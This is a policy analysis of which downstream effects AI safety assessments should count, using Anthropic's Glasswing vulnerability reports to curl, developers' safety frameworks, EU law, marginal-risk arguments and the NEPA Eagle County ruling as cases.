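An open report does not always describe a dangerous flaw. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without review by an outside security firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the results for 34 of the 45 curl reports. The project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, had confirmed six as minor and had not yet decided on nine.

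Anthropic's headline accuracy rate of 94.2% covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. The company also counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainers see no need to fix it, so a report can be correct by Anthropic's definition and still waste maintainers' time.

### What an assessment could have said in advance

An assessor writing in March 2026, just before Glasswing, could have predicted much of this. Test results already suggested that the number of reports would jump. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that on one academic test, language models found under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

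The effects would have fallen on the maintainers of open-source projects and, through them, on everyone who runs their software. Glasswing's corporate partners had chosen to take part and mostly had security staff, but a maintainer could receive dozens of reports without asking for any.

Assessing reports was the obvious bottleneck, since curl had already stopped paying rewards for them because of the volume. Anthropic also has a backlog. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws. Hiring more reviewers would help remove false reports, but it would also send the real ones to maintainers faster.

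The baseline is harder to establish. Good AI reports were already arriving before Glasswing, and other people's tools would have found some of the same flaws, so comparing a project's workload before and after April would overstate Glasswing's effect. It would have been better to choose at random which of several equally important projects to scan first, then compare their workloads. The projects still waiting would have shown how many reports arrive without a Glasswing scan. Anthropic could still do this for the less urgent scans.

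The assessor should have measured the number of unresolved reports per project and the time taken to deal with each one. The number of flaws found measures only how well the model works. Anthropic calls patches a more reliable guide to impact than its accuracy rate, though patches take time to appear. The dashboard also shows an earlier warning sign, that maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of the reports by November.

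Finally, a developer needs to decide in advance when to slow down reporting. One possible rule is to stop sending minor reports to a project whenever it has more open reports than it resolved in the previous month. A project that resolves ten a month and has 30 open would receive no more minor reports until it caught up. Reports of serious flaws would still go out at once, because delaying them puts users at risk. This rule needs accurate severity ratings, but in the May update, outside reviewers or Anthropic's staff agreed with only 62.4% of the model's serious ratings.

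Anthropic has since adopted parts of this approach. It considers severity and maintainers' existing workload when it contacts them, and it says it agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project. It has not published a numerical threshold for slowing down.

An assessment written in late 2025 would probably have done worse. AI reports were still mostly bad, so the natural plan would have been to filter out false ones. The larger burden came from accurate reports, which such a filter would let through.

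### The case for early release

Anthropic's main defence is that other developers will soon have models as capable as its own. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as a period in which defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. On this view, sparing a maintainer from overload in 2026 would leave the same flaw for an attacker to find in 2027. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about AI, accepted the argument in April and thought the restrictions were a reasonable trade-off.

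The company has widened access since then. In August it let business customers scan their own code with a newer model, though they could not question the model directly. It also offered $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the company merged its early-access programmes into three tiers in October. The credits may help maintainers less than the sum suggests, because they pay for AI use, while Stenberg's team lacks time to assess reports.

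Garrity doubts that the danger justified the attention it received. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, traced 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. But the number exploited would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

Garrity also cites the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as evidence that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of its own findings. If someone else had already reported the flaw, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn. The ledger has 419 withdrawn entries, some of them withdrawn for other reasons.

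Criticism of the secrecy is stronger. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that outsiders had to take the company's word for the rest. Anthropic withholds details to avoid helping attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that people can later check that the released details match the ones it recorded, but the fingerprints don't let anyone judge the unpublished findings now.

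Figures for all software give a sense of Glasswing's scale. According to VulnCheck, 93,450 flaws had been recorded worldwide in 2026 by early November, and the 442 traced to Anthropic are about 0.5% of them. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws were found with AI, how many attackers would have found anyway, or how many attacks the discoveries prevented.

The 45 reports that Anthropic sent directly to curl are also a small part of its workload, less than five days' worth at ten reports a day. If Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws, Stenberg would still have been overloaded, though other people may be using its models to write some of the reports he receives. A developer's slow-down rule limits only the reports that the developer itself sends.

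Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will allow 30 days before publishing a serious flaw and 45 days for others, instead of 90. This will test how much faster maintainers can work. The paper argues that flaws no longer stay secret as long, because different models increasingly find the same ones. The new limits do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

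The company accepts that this may put more pressure on maintainers, and it will include a suggested fix where it can. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a project that receives three at once and has to patch them one after another would need six weeks and miss the new deadline.

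## What do current safety assessments cover?

Most safety assessments test what a model can do, and few examine its effects on people and institutions. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 evaluations from January 2018 to December 2023 and sorted them by the three layers proposed by Weidinger and colleagues: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Most of the evaluations covered only a model's output. Studies of users or of wider effects were rare, though less so for socioeconomic and environmental harms.

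Rauh and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many of the evaluations came from developers' launch announcements, which focus on capabilities. Outsiders can send questions to a commercial model but can't inspect its training data or filters. AI researchers also favour automated tests because they already know how to run them. Two commonly reused tests of gender bias were designed to check whether a program can tell who a pronoun refers to. Of the 95 evaluations of bias and toxic content, 23% measured whether a model links certain jobs with men or women, so other kinds of bias got less attention.

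That search covered only publications in English, and many tests have appeared since 2023. One of its warnings still applies: a test without context can detect only the harms its designers expected.

### What developers report at release

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the largest later count in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They read 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by independent researchers. They scored both groups in seven categories, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for an evaluation described in enough detail to interpret the results. On average, developers' reports scored 0.77 and independent evaluations scored 2.64.

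Part of this gap probably comes from how the sample was built. Reuel and colleagues found the independent studies by searching for evaluations in each category, so a study of bias would naturally score well on bias. A developer's report got a zero for every category it left out.

The average scores also fell over time in most categories. They are calculated from the quarterly scores and cover 17 models from 2022 and 47 from the first nine months of 2025.

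| Category | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The 2022 sample is small, and the mix of developers changed between the two years. However, Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same company. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. The decline wasn't steady. The average score for bias in the third quarter of 2025 was the highest since early 2023.

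Environmental reporting fell the most, although developers had already shown they could do it. Interviews with ten people at commercial and non-profit developers help explain why. One said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said their company downplayed bias because of the political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the pattern in the scores.

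None of the seven categories covers downstream effects such as crowded courts or lost website traffic. Reuel and colleagues followed an existing scheme that separates a model's own properties from its effects on people and society, including trust, inequality, jobs and concentration of authority. They left out the effects on people and society because these depend on how organisations deploy a model, which its developer may not know. This was a reasonable choice for a survey of release reports, but it means that the best available count doesn't show whether anyone assesses society-wide effects. Developers seldom report even their own energy use, which outsiders can't measure reliably, so they are unlikely to report much about less direct effects.

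### What could stop a release

Leading developers also publish frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks matter more than ordinary reporting because a bad result can delay a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to meet five criteria:

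1. *Plausible.* There is an identifiable way for advanced AI to cause severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* Tests of a model's capabilities closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new.* Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

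Few of the effects that researchers have measured so far would qualify. For example, AI plausibly caused much of the rise in US federal cases brought by people without lawyers, but the harm is far smaller than thousands of deaths, and the rise took several years. This effect also fails the second criterion, because a test of how well a model drafts a complaint does not measure how many complaints a court will receive.

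OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in this version of the framework, from April 2025. The company argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level of a system or a whole society, and that the risks didn't meet its criteria. It still addresses them through its published rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also says its wider safety work covers many harms below the framework's threshold. However, a model's skill at persuading people can no longer hold up its release under the framework.

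Legal requirements have since brought part of the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet EU and Californian rules, includes "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also sets a lower bar for severity, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But it sets risk levels only for the other three categories, not for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

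Influence operations do need accounts and an audience as well as a persuasive model. But monitoring can lead to a decision only if someone has set a limit on how much manipulation is acceptable, and OpenAI has not published one.

The two documents exist side by side. When it announced the newer one, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was rewriting that framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence about the hacking ability of a coming model, Astra. On 1 September OpenAI was still using the existing framework, under which Astra became the first model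 to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Since cyberattacks prompted the rewrite, it may not change how the framework treats slower effects on society.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction on persuasion, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that could cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This framework too labels the part on manipulation exploratory. The company recommends only fairly modest protection against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

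Google DeepMind (2026) tested for manipulation by randomly assigning people to use no AI, a model without explicit instructions to steer them, or a model with such instructions, and then measuring changes in their attitudes and behaviour. This covers the human interaction layer, which most evaluations miss, but it can't show what happens to an election or a public debate when millions of people use the model.

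The rest of the Google DeepMind framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment. It mentions structural risks, mainly as risks that automated AI research could make worse. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harms, but only for weapons and for AI research and misalignment.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds include help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research that could rapidly upset the global balance of power. The last is an effect on society, but on a far larger scale than effects such as crowded tribunals.

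Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry because the total risk depends on what several developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This resembles the structural view of risk, in which one participant's restraint changes little. Anthropic applies the argument to catastrophes, but it applies equally well to the flood of public comments.

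### Research outside the frameworks

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all describe their frameworks as one part of a wider safety effort. Anthropic cites its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind cites Google's other responsibility practices. OpenAI studies the emotional effects of its products and whether they treat users fairly.

The companies also do economic research. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work involved, and OpenAI has worked with outside economists on how people use ChatGPT. This research uses records that nobody else holds. It can show which occupations use AI most, but not what happened to workers who were never hired or to a website whose readers left, because the records don't include them. Anthropic's public count of software flaws that maintainers have fixed comes closer to measuring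 a downstream effect, since it tracks flaw reports after they leave the company.

This research can change a company's plans, but the published frameworks don't set a level of job losses or institutional overload that would require a company to delay a release.

### What EU law calls systemic risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the AI supply chain.

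This definition covers many kinds of harm, but only when the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Unfair rejection of job applicants harms a fundamental right, but a simple screening program can also cause it, so the risk may not qualify.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The longer of the two lists in Appendix 1 of its safety and security chapter covers five broad types of risk, taken from the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include concentration of power and risks to democratic processes, economic security, the environment, privacy and non-discrimination. Developers who sign the code agree to consider these types and identify any systemic risks that their own model poses.

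The shorter list names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The appendix also describes features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. Some fit downstream effects well, including growing with a model's reach, cascading and being hard to reverse.

An early draft of the code included large-scale discrimination among the main risks. A later draft moved it to an optional list, and civil-society groups and several politicians who had negotiated the Act objected that a code of practice shouldn't narrow what the law covers. Critics also objected that developers would have to assess largely hypothetical dangers, while assessing harms with better evidence, such as discrimination, would be optional. Evidence from hiring partly supports this complaint, because researchers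 have measured unequal pass rates in real applications.

The case for the short list rests on the Act's wording, which defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities. A risk that older or weaker models already pose hardly fits that definition, while serious help with a novel cyberattack clearly depends on those capabilities. A short list also gives developers and regulators something they can test. The final code still requires signatories to consider risks beyond the four listed.

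OpenAI's governance framework currently addresses only the four compulsory categories. The company may have considered further risks and rejected them, but a reader can't tell from the document. The compulsory list led OpenAI to bring manipulation back into its public commitments, but the longer list has had no visible effect so far.

### Reach as a reason to assess

The Act also considers reach when classifying models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models using a list of criteria. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

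A stronger proposal would treat wide use as a reason in itself to assess a model, however capable it is. Much of the evidence on monoculture supports this. In the earlier hiring example, the same mistake did far more damage as more employers adopted the model, even though its abilities stayed the same.

A model's reach is unknown before release and may stay unknown afterwards, especially if people can download the model. A rule based on reach would therefore work best if it required a new assessment once use passed a certain level. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may consider the scale of deployment when judging the risk that remains after safeguards, but only for the dangers the framework covers.

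### The precedent for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 34, they must assess their systemic risks every year, and again before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, public debate and elections, public security, gender-based violence, public health, the protection of children and people's wellbeing. Companies must also consider how the design of their services, including their recommendation systems, contributes to these risks.

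This is much closer to an assessment of downstream effects than anything in the AI developers' frameworks. The fundamental rights in Article 34 include the freedom and pluralism of the media, so a company whose large search engine answers readers' questions itself has a reason to assess the effects on news publishers. The law also shows that governments can require a company to assess effects it doesn't fully control.

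The reports have been less useful. The first ones became public in late 2024, and a coalition of civil-society groups that reviewed them criticized them for focusing on content posted by users and not enough on the platforms' own design. The groups also found few measurements that would let an outsider judge whether the safeguards worked. A platform can describe a risk to elections, list its precautions and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable without giving any figures.

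The duty has been more useful as a basis for enforcement, which a voluntary framework would not have provided. In December 2024, after a Romanian court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election, the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risks to elections.

An AI developer that copied this model could easily produce the same kind of report. To prevent that, a regulator could require a few outcome measures for each risk, chosen in advance, and the comparison group the company will use.

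### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts with the backing of some 30 governments, summarises research rather than assessing particular models. It is broader than the companies' frameworks because systemic risks are one of its three main groups of risks. Its chapters on these risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

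The report found no clear effect on total employment but early signs of weaker demand for young workers in some occupations exposed to AI, which the payroll studies from later in 2026 broadly support. Its discussion of autonomy covers people's tendency to accept AI output without checking it and the growing use of AI companions.

The first edition, in January 2025, covered more kinds of systemic risk, including market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to emerging risks from the most capable systems, a limit similar to the one in the AI Act's definition. It has no separate chapters on crowded courts, shrinking forums or lost website traffic.

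## Which downstream effects should a safety assessment count?

Developers' published assessments leave out most downstream effects, and people disagree about whether they should. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing an assessor's decision to count an effect (recording it, estimating its size and monitoring it after release) with a developer's decision to delay a release because of it. The arguments for a wide scope mostly support counting, while the arguments for a narrow scope are mostly about delay.

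### The case for a wide scope

Supporters of a wide scope argue that the harm can be large. Critics can reply that most measured effects are small for each person, and that adding up small losses is misleading. If a product wastes one second for each of a billion people, the total is about 32 years, but hardly anyone would consider that as bad as taking 32 years from one person's life. This is a good reason not to add up trivial losses, but it has less force when the harm falls heavily on a few people, such as applicants whom every employer's software rejects, or when it damages institutions that catch other harms. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the failures people most often overlook weaken the institutions that would have caught errors. For example, a journal whose reviewers have less time per paper misses more mistakes, including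 those in papers written without AI. They offer a framework and no new data, so they explain why this kind of harm would matter but not how common it is.

Supporters also argue that the developer's choices contribute to the harm, since the developer decides what the model refuses, what it costs and whether anyone can download it. Some object that deployers and users make free choices, and that nobody asks a paper mill to assess the effects of junk mail. But a developer can change how its model behaves in every product at once, whereas a paper mill has no control over what people print. An assessor can also count an effect without blaming the developer for it, just as planners forecast the traffic around a new stadium.

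Finally, the developer alone holds some of the evidence, such as its own test results and usage records. But it sees little of the harm itself, so it should share its usage data with people who can see the harm rather than judge it alone.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the standard IEEE 7010 already requires organisations to identify groups that a system affects indirectly. Its list for self-driving cars includes taxi unions, urban planners and parking enforcers. Current standards are much vaguer about which kinds of impact to assess.

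### The case for a narrow scope

Opponents of counting these effects argue that nobody can predict them well. Großmann, who wants developers to assess effects on society, agrees that prediction is difficult in complex systems. In late 2025, an assessor would probably have prepared software maintainers for false reports, but accurate ones turned out to be the larger burden. Still, the direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size, and an assessor who expects submissions to rise has enough reason to start counting them. Catastrophes are hard to predict too. Großmann objects that a focus on catastrophic risks assumes people can identify them in advance, although small changes can combine and cross thresholds unexpectedly. That may be true, but it doesn't help an assessor choose which of many small changes to study. Poor prediction is a reason to measure more after release and not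 to block a release over speculative effects.

A wide scope could also slow assessments down and take attention away from catastrophic risks. Dobkin (2025), in *NEPA Narrowed*, writes that lawsuits widened the scope of US environmental reviews, which made them slower and more expensive and raised the question of whether a law meant to require disclosure had become a tool for blocking projects. An AI company could hire economists to study court filings without taking anyone off its biological weapons tests. But its executives have limited time before a release, and if they have to read a long list of social effects, they could miss a finding that should stop it.

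This supports having a short list of effects that can block a release and a longer list that the company only measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a good test for the short list that is similar to OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk.

Private companies may also lack the legitimacy to steer society. If a developer decided that local newspapers matter more than readers' time and trained its model to say less about the news, it would be making a trade-off that no voter chose. In a related criticism, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk from AI in defence and national security, and so subverted democratic processes.

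A developer that leaves its effect on newspapers out of an assessment also makes a trade-off but doesn't disclose it. If it measures the effect and publishes the result, regulators and voters can decide what to do. Whoever chooses the measure still influences the debate, so the people affected should help choose it.

The remaining argument is that if one developer held back, another would cause the same effect. This argument depends on the idea of marginal risk and has influenced developers' policies the most.

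### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk added to a baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider the marginal approach generally sensible and easier to apply, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate the total reliably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

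Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack would succeed 10 times a year without modern AI, 30 times with the models already available, and 32 times if a new model were released. The new model would add only 2 successful attacks a year to the current figure, but the total would be 22 higher than without modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends comparing AI with earlier technologies such as search engines, a baseline that doesn't change when another company releases a model.

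If each release may add 5% to the existing risk, the baseline rises every time, and 20 releases can multiply the risk by 1.05^20, or about 2.7, without breaking the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this could lead to exponential growth in risk. A comparison at release can also miss later effects. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a downloadable model adds little risk if it only copies cheap, widely available abilities, but says this doesn't establish how much harm it could cause downstream.

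Other industries use baselines more strictly. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art, which stops risk from gradually increasing. Some regulators also set an absolute limit on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

### Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release

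By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes one of the most detailed clauses. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements as long as it does four things:

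- confirms rigorously that the risks have changed
- acknowledges the adjustment publicly
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's

The clause has a sensible purpose. If a rival's model already gives attackers what they want, refusing the same requests stops few of them and still inconveniences honest researchers.

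Williams and colleagues show that this reasoning works only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. The reasoning also fails for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad health advice, because a second careless product reaches people the first did not. The company also has to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, when it may struggle to judge its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticises Microsoft's framework for making the company's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

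OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's slows a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. Every company with such a clause could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and could lower them again if an even less careful developer appeared.

Anthropic had a similar clause and rewrote its policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did less. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and promises stronger safeguards only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards already in place.

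Anthropic now promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total risk. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Williams and Freund disliked the rewritten policy at first but came to see it more positively. They prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, and the old clause gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution was small. They also warn that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

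### How every company can pass the test

The same reasoning can excuse a slower effect. Suppose a journal can review 100 papers a month. It would receive 90 without AI and receives 130 with it. Five equally popular chatbots account for the 40 extra papers, eight each. If one developer made its chatbot refuse to write papers, nine in ten of the authors it turned away would switch to another chatbot, so the journal would receive 129.2 papers instead of 130. The developer could correctly report that its marginal effect is 0.8 papers a month and that the journal would be overloaded anyway. The other four developers could report the same. Together, the five reports would account for only four of the 40 extra papers the chatbots caused.

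Each report is accurate about what would change if one company acted alone, but none covers what would change if all five acted. Meta's February 2025 framework had the same gap. It defined a risk as critical only if the threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies had equally capable models, each could truthfully say that the scenario would occur without its own.

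The blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* objects that there are only three to ten leading developers, so one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disputed this with an example of three developers and independent 80% probabilities. Suppose 80% is each developer's chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is then 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With only two developers, it is 96%, so the third adds 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If each had a 1% chance, the total would be 2.97%, and removing one developer would cut it by about a third.

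The post's arithmetic therefore works for rare, independent harms but fails for harms that are almost certain to happen anyway. Overload is often such a harm, so the marginal test is especially unsuitable for it.

An assessor should estimate what one company could change alone, to see whether its refusal would help, and what all comparable models do together, to see whether the harm deserves attention. A company's share of use gives a rough estimate of its share of the harm, in this case eight papers out of 40. If the combined effect is large but one company could change little alone, companies need a common rule. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that differing thresholds put companies under pressure to match the weakest, and it develops common ones for cyberattacks, biological risks and automated AI research. For slower effects, developers could begin by agreeing on a format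 for sharing usage data.

### Harms that work through prices

Economists distinguish losses that destroy value from losses matched by someone else's gain. Factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing is the first kind, because nobody gains what the neighbours lose. If a new bakery forces an old one to cut its prices, and customers save €500 a week as a result, the old bakery loses the same €500. Economists call this second kind of effect a pecuniary externality. The baker's loss is real, but society as a whole is no poorer. A safety assessment that treated every such loss as a harm would count against almost any useful invention.

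This argument assumes that markets work well. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that effects through prices can leave society worse off when information is imperfect or some markets are missing. There are good reasons to count some of these effects when assessing AI.

*Market power.* A company that dominates a market can gain without offering anything better. If pricing software keeps petrol above the competitive price, some drivers stay at home even though they would have paid more than the fuel costs to supply, and nobody else gains the value of their lost trips. Google's search summaries are useful, but Google also controls how readers find websites, so at least part of the publishers' loss may come from that control.

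An assessor can count the costs of rapid change even if the economy eventually gains. Workers and firms can usually move to other work, but moving takes time and money. If demand for a skill falls by a fifth over 20 years, older workers retire and students choose other courses, but if the same fall happens in one year, some people lose their savings while they retrain.

*Loss of a public good.* A local newspaper that investigates the council also helps residents who never buy it. If its income falls and the investigations stop, those residents lose something that nobody else gains. The comparison with bakeries also fails here, because a search summary needs somebody to write the articles, whereas a new bakery doesn't need the old one's bread.

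Higher phone prices are closer to the ordinary case, since buyers pay more and memory makers receive more. A euro matters more to a poor buyer than to a chipmaker's shareholders, but many economists would deal with that through taxes and benefits, which governments are better placed to handle than an AI developer.

### How far downstream must an agency look?

American lawyers have argued over a similar question since the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) became law in 1970. The act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them, but it doesn't forbid harmful projects.

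The Supreme Court narrowed the duty in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes the case. A coalition of seven Utah counties and a railroad wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved it without analysing the effects of extra drilling in the basin or of refining the oil elsewhere. An appeals court found the Board's review inadequate because the railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production and the Board had the power to refuse permission.

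The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that the Board did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects separate in time or place from the railway (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). Courts must also defer substantially to agencies on how far a review should extend. The majority called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Columbia Law School, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition*, 2025).

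An agency may have to assess effects far from a project if the project itself causes them, such as run-off that harms fish many miles away. It usually doesn't have to assess harm from a separate project that somebody else would start and that the agency doesn't regulate.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, reached the same result by asking whether the Board could have acted on the information. She concluded that the Board could not legally reject the railway because of harm from the products it would carry, so it didn't have to study that harm. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* praises this reasoning because it ties the scope of a review to what the agency must consider in its decision.

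Papers written with a developer's own chatbot resemble the run-off, since they come directly from the developer's product. Another company's hiring software resembles the refinery, so the majority's test might exclude it. Sotomayor's test might include it if the developer supplies the model under terms it can enforce. The railway could not have refused certain kinds of freight, because it would have been a common carrier, but a developer can refuse customers and forbid uses. The developer loses most of that control once people can download the model.

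Federal rules required agencies to assess *cumulative effects* from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024. These are the effects of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions. Ten factories might each warm a river too little to matter but together kill its fish, just as the five chatbots together overload the journal. Courts also stopped agencies from dividing a project into small pieces to make each look harmless.

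The Trump administration withdrew the rules in February 2025 and told agencies to avoid the concept. Kranz and Perls think the Supreme Court's ruling makes it uncertain whether courts will still demand it. According to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Federal Agency Review Under NEPA*, many agencies have since revised their rules on indirect effects, citing the decision. In *Repealing Environmental Laws Magna Carta*, Lazarus (2025) fears that the Court's reasoning could contribute to a broader unravelling of environmental law.

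The Court assumed that other agencies would review the separate projects. Kranz and Perls object that it gave no evidence for this, and more projects may become exempt from review. The same problem arises if a developer leaves hiring software out of its assessment because the employer should assess it, but the employer never does. People can at least challenge a federal agency's review in court, but they usually can't do the same when a developer sets the scope of a voluntary assessment.

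### Five tests applied to five cases

These arguments suggest five tests. They are a proposal, and no regulator uses this exact set.

- *Severity.* How bad is the effect for the people it hits hardest, and does it damage an institution that others rely on?
- *Reversibility.* If people noticed the harm after a year, could they undo it?
- *Causal share.* How large is the joint effect of all comparable systems, and roughly how much of it comes from this one?
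- *Foreseeability.* Could a careful assessor have expected at least the direction of the effect? Großmann points out that negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time. By that standard, nobody could blame an AI system that had invented the design behind today's language models in 2000 for harms those models cause now.
- *Ability to act.* Can the assessor reduce the effect, or give useful information to somebody who can?

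An assessor should count an effect that is severe or hard to reverse if comparable systems together cause a sizeable part of it. The assessor should estimate foreseeable effects before release and watch for others afterwards. The results should go to whoever can act on them. This approach is broader than Sotomayor's test, because a developer that can't solve a problem may still hold data that a journal or regulator needs.

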